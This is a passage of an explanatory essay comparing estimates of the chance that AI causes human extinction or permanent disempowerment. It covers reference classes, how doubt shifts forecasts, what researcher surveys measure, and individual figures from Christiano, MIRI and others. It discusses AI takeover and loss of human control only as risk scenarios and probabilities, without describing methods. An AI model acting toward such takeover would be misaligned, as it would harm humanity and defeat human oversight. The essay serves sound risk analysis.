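| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| People invent something that looks threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Companies sell a new product | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The share of humanity's present resources that AI ends up controlling ranges from 5% to 60%. On this evidence, people are much more likely to lose a lot of control than to die out.

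Each row has obvious problems. Asteroids don't plan, so their record may be too reassuring. Most species that humans wiped out couldn't negotiate or write laws, so their fate may be a poor guide to ours. No invention has ever killed everyone, but we wouldn't be here if one had, so that record is weak evidence of safety.

Freitas-Groff estimates a probability from a record with no extinctions by using a standard statistical assumption, which gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. With 81 harmless inventions, that is 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into seven broad categories would give 6%. A similar problem arises in counting an AI's possible goals, where the answer changed with how finely one divided them.

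The result also depends on the type of average. The 6.7% for species is an ordinary weighted mean. Using a geometric mean, which gives less influence to the few very high values, lowers it to 0.5%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise still shows what a forecast depends on. The highest figures come from comparing the arrival of AI to the arrival of humans among the other animals. The comparison with past inventions gives low single-digit percentages, and few of the classes support odds of extinction above 50%. That is a reason to ask people who put the risk at 95% what makes AI so different from nearly everything else. They answer that nothing else on the list was smarter than us, but their forecast then depends on that argument rather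 than on any historical record.

### Doubting one's own model

All these methods could be wrong in ways their users haven't noticed. If you trust your argument with probability c, it gives a probability m, and you would believe f if it failed, then your overall probability should be

c × m + (1 − c) × f

Suppose someone has an argument that implies a 99% chance of extinction from superintelligence. They are 80% confident in the argument, and without it they would put the chance of extinction at 30%. Their overall estimate should be about 85%. To justify an estimate of 95%, they would have to be about 94% confident in the argument.

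Doubt has an even larger relative effect on very low figures. Suppose the strong optimist is 90% confident in the calculation that gave 0.01%, and would say 10% if it were wrong. The overall figure is then about 1%, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

Doubt about an argument pulls people towards the probability they would give without it, which need not be 50%. Someone who judges by past technologies might move towards a figure near 1%, while Yudkowsky would presumably have other reasons for pessimism and hardly move. Still, people who disagree this much about where to start should find near-certainty harder to justify, since they can see that well-informed people start elsewhere.

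Cappelen and colleagues suggest accounting for such doubt by adding a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving that layer a 20% chance would cut their pessimist's probability of doom from 66% to 52%. A fair calculation would also include routes to doom that nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to tell whether these outnumber the unknown survival stories.

### What the surveys measure

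The most quoted survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, asks, without specifying a date, for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

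AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

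A researcher who expected everyone to survive under permanent AI rule could have given a high answer to this question. People often leave this out when they repeat the number. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

The Forecasting Research Institute asks something narrower. In May and June 2026 its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

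| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This leaves out a bloodless takeover and includes disasters that billions of people survive. So the 10% in the last column and the 10% from AI Impacts agree only by coincidence.

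Thresholds can be much lower still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business carried on as usual. The study counts either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so we can infer very little about extinction from these estimates.

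The estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it, so this group was likely to give higher numbers than AI researchers in general. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

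Some people decline to give any number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others call it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group says nobody knows enough to estimate it. A median leaves out that last group, which makes the field look more willing to forecast than it is.

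### What individuals mean by their numbers

Christiano showed in 2023 how many different answers one person can give. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AIs that those AIs build. He also estimated an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. That is half of his takeover figure, so he thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill most people.

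He added 9% for most humans dying in other ways around the same time, such as in a more destructive war. His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He asked people to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another for the same probability.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's 46% among individual estimates ranging from 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Anyone who read these as estimates of the chance of extinction would overstate Christiano's at least fourfold. The figures are also three years old. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible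 loss of control very soon, which sounds more urgent but isn't a percentage.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean literal extinction. Soares says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that literally everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". But their confidence is conditional. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes that governments don't step in. Someone who accepted 90% but gave governments an even chance of stopping the race in time would have an overall P(doom) of about 45%.

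Other recent estimates differ in their dates and conditions as much as in their size. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave no date, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's next ten years to "this decade", which would leave about four years.

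With the definitions attached, the main figures look like this.

| Source | What it measures | By when, and on what condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later about 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No date | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die because of a takeover | Within about ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
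| AI Impacts, taken in 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100, depending on the pace of progress | Median 2% or 10% |
| Freitas-Groff | Extinction caused by AGI | 2070 | 0.01% to 17% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| MIRI, 2025 | Extinction | No date; governments don't respond aggressively | Over 90% |

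Some critics object to putting any probability on extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction and then publish the result. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls such figures, including his own estimate of 10–20%, a "wild guess" and a gut feeling.

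Forecasters can at least test themselves on smaller events. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and such forecasts can be checked against what happens. A good record on events of that size would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting a superintelligence's goals.

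Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than human researchers ever have. Their answers shouldn't count as 241 more opinions, because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.
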